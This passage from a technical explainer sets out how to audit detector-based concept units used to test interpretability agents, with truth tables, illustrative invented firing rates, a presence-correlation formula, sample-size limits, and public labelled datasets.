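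A builder can measure most of these errors before any agent sees the unit. The method is to write down the unit's intended truth table, collect labelled photographs for each row, run the unit on them and publish how often it fires. For "dog, given a leash", the result might look like this, with invented numbers:

| 100 photographs of each kind | Should fire | Fires |
|---|---|---|
| Dog with a leash | 100 | 78 |
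| Dog without a leash | 0 | 12 |
| Leash without a dog | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

The builder should then look at the failures. If most of the 12 leashless dogs wear a harness, the unit responds to "dog, given a leash or harness", and the answer key should accept that description too. An agent could receive one mark for matching the label and another for matching the audited behaviour.

The photographs without the concept need to include objects that the detector is likely to mistake for it, such as ropes and cords for "tail", because a hundred random pictures might contain no ropes. Some photographs should also be ambiguous, and the builder can report those separately, as in the OWLv2 check.

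Compound units need their own audits because errors combine. If Grounding DINO finds 95% of dogs and 80% of leashes, and the misses are independent, a context-gated unit that requires both fires on only 76% of the pictures that should activate it. If each half of a disjunctive unit fires falsely on 5% of pictures, also independently, the whole unit fires falsely on almost 10%.

A builder who wants one number for a single-concept unit can use the presence correlation from the SAM 3 benchmark. With TP correct detections, TN correct rejections, FP false alarms and FN misses, it is

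(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A "tail" unit that fires on 90 of 100 pictures with tails and 20 of 100 without them has a correlation of 0.70 with the presence of tails. Evaluations should still report both firing rates alongside the correlation, because a unit that misses tails and a unit that fires on ropes can have the same correlation but mislead agents in different ways.

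The number of photographs limits what an audit can establish. If a unit never fires on 30 photographs without its concept, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10% (with 95% confidence). With 100 photographs, the limit is about 3%. At 100 per row, auditing all 88 units on MAIA's list would take 26,200 runs, but many photographs could be used for several units.

Some of the labels already exist. Bianchi and colleagues built their test on PACO, a public dataset with labels for 75 kinds of objects, 456 kinds of object parts and 55 attributes. A missing label in PACO doesn't always mean the attribute is absent, so they corrected some cases by hand. The SAM 3 benchmark is also public and includes confusable phrases that don't match the picture. The detector may make different mistakes on generated pictures, so if an agent mostly uses those, the builder should run the same truth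 table on generated pictures that people have checked.
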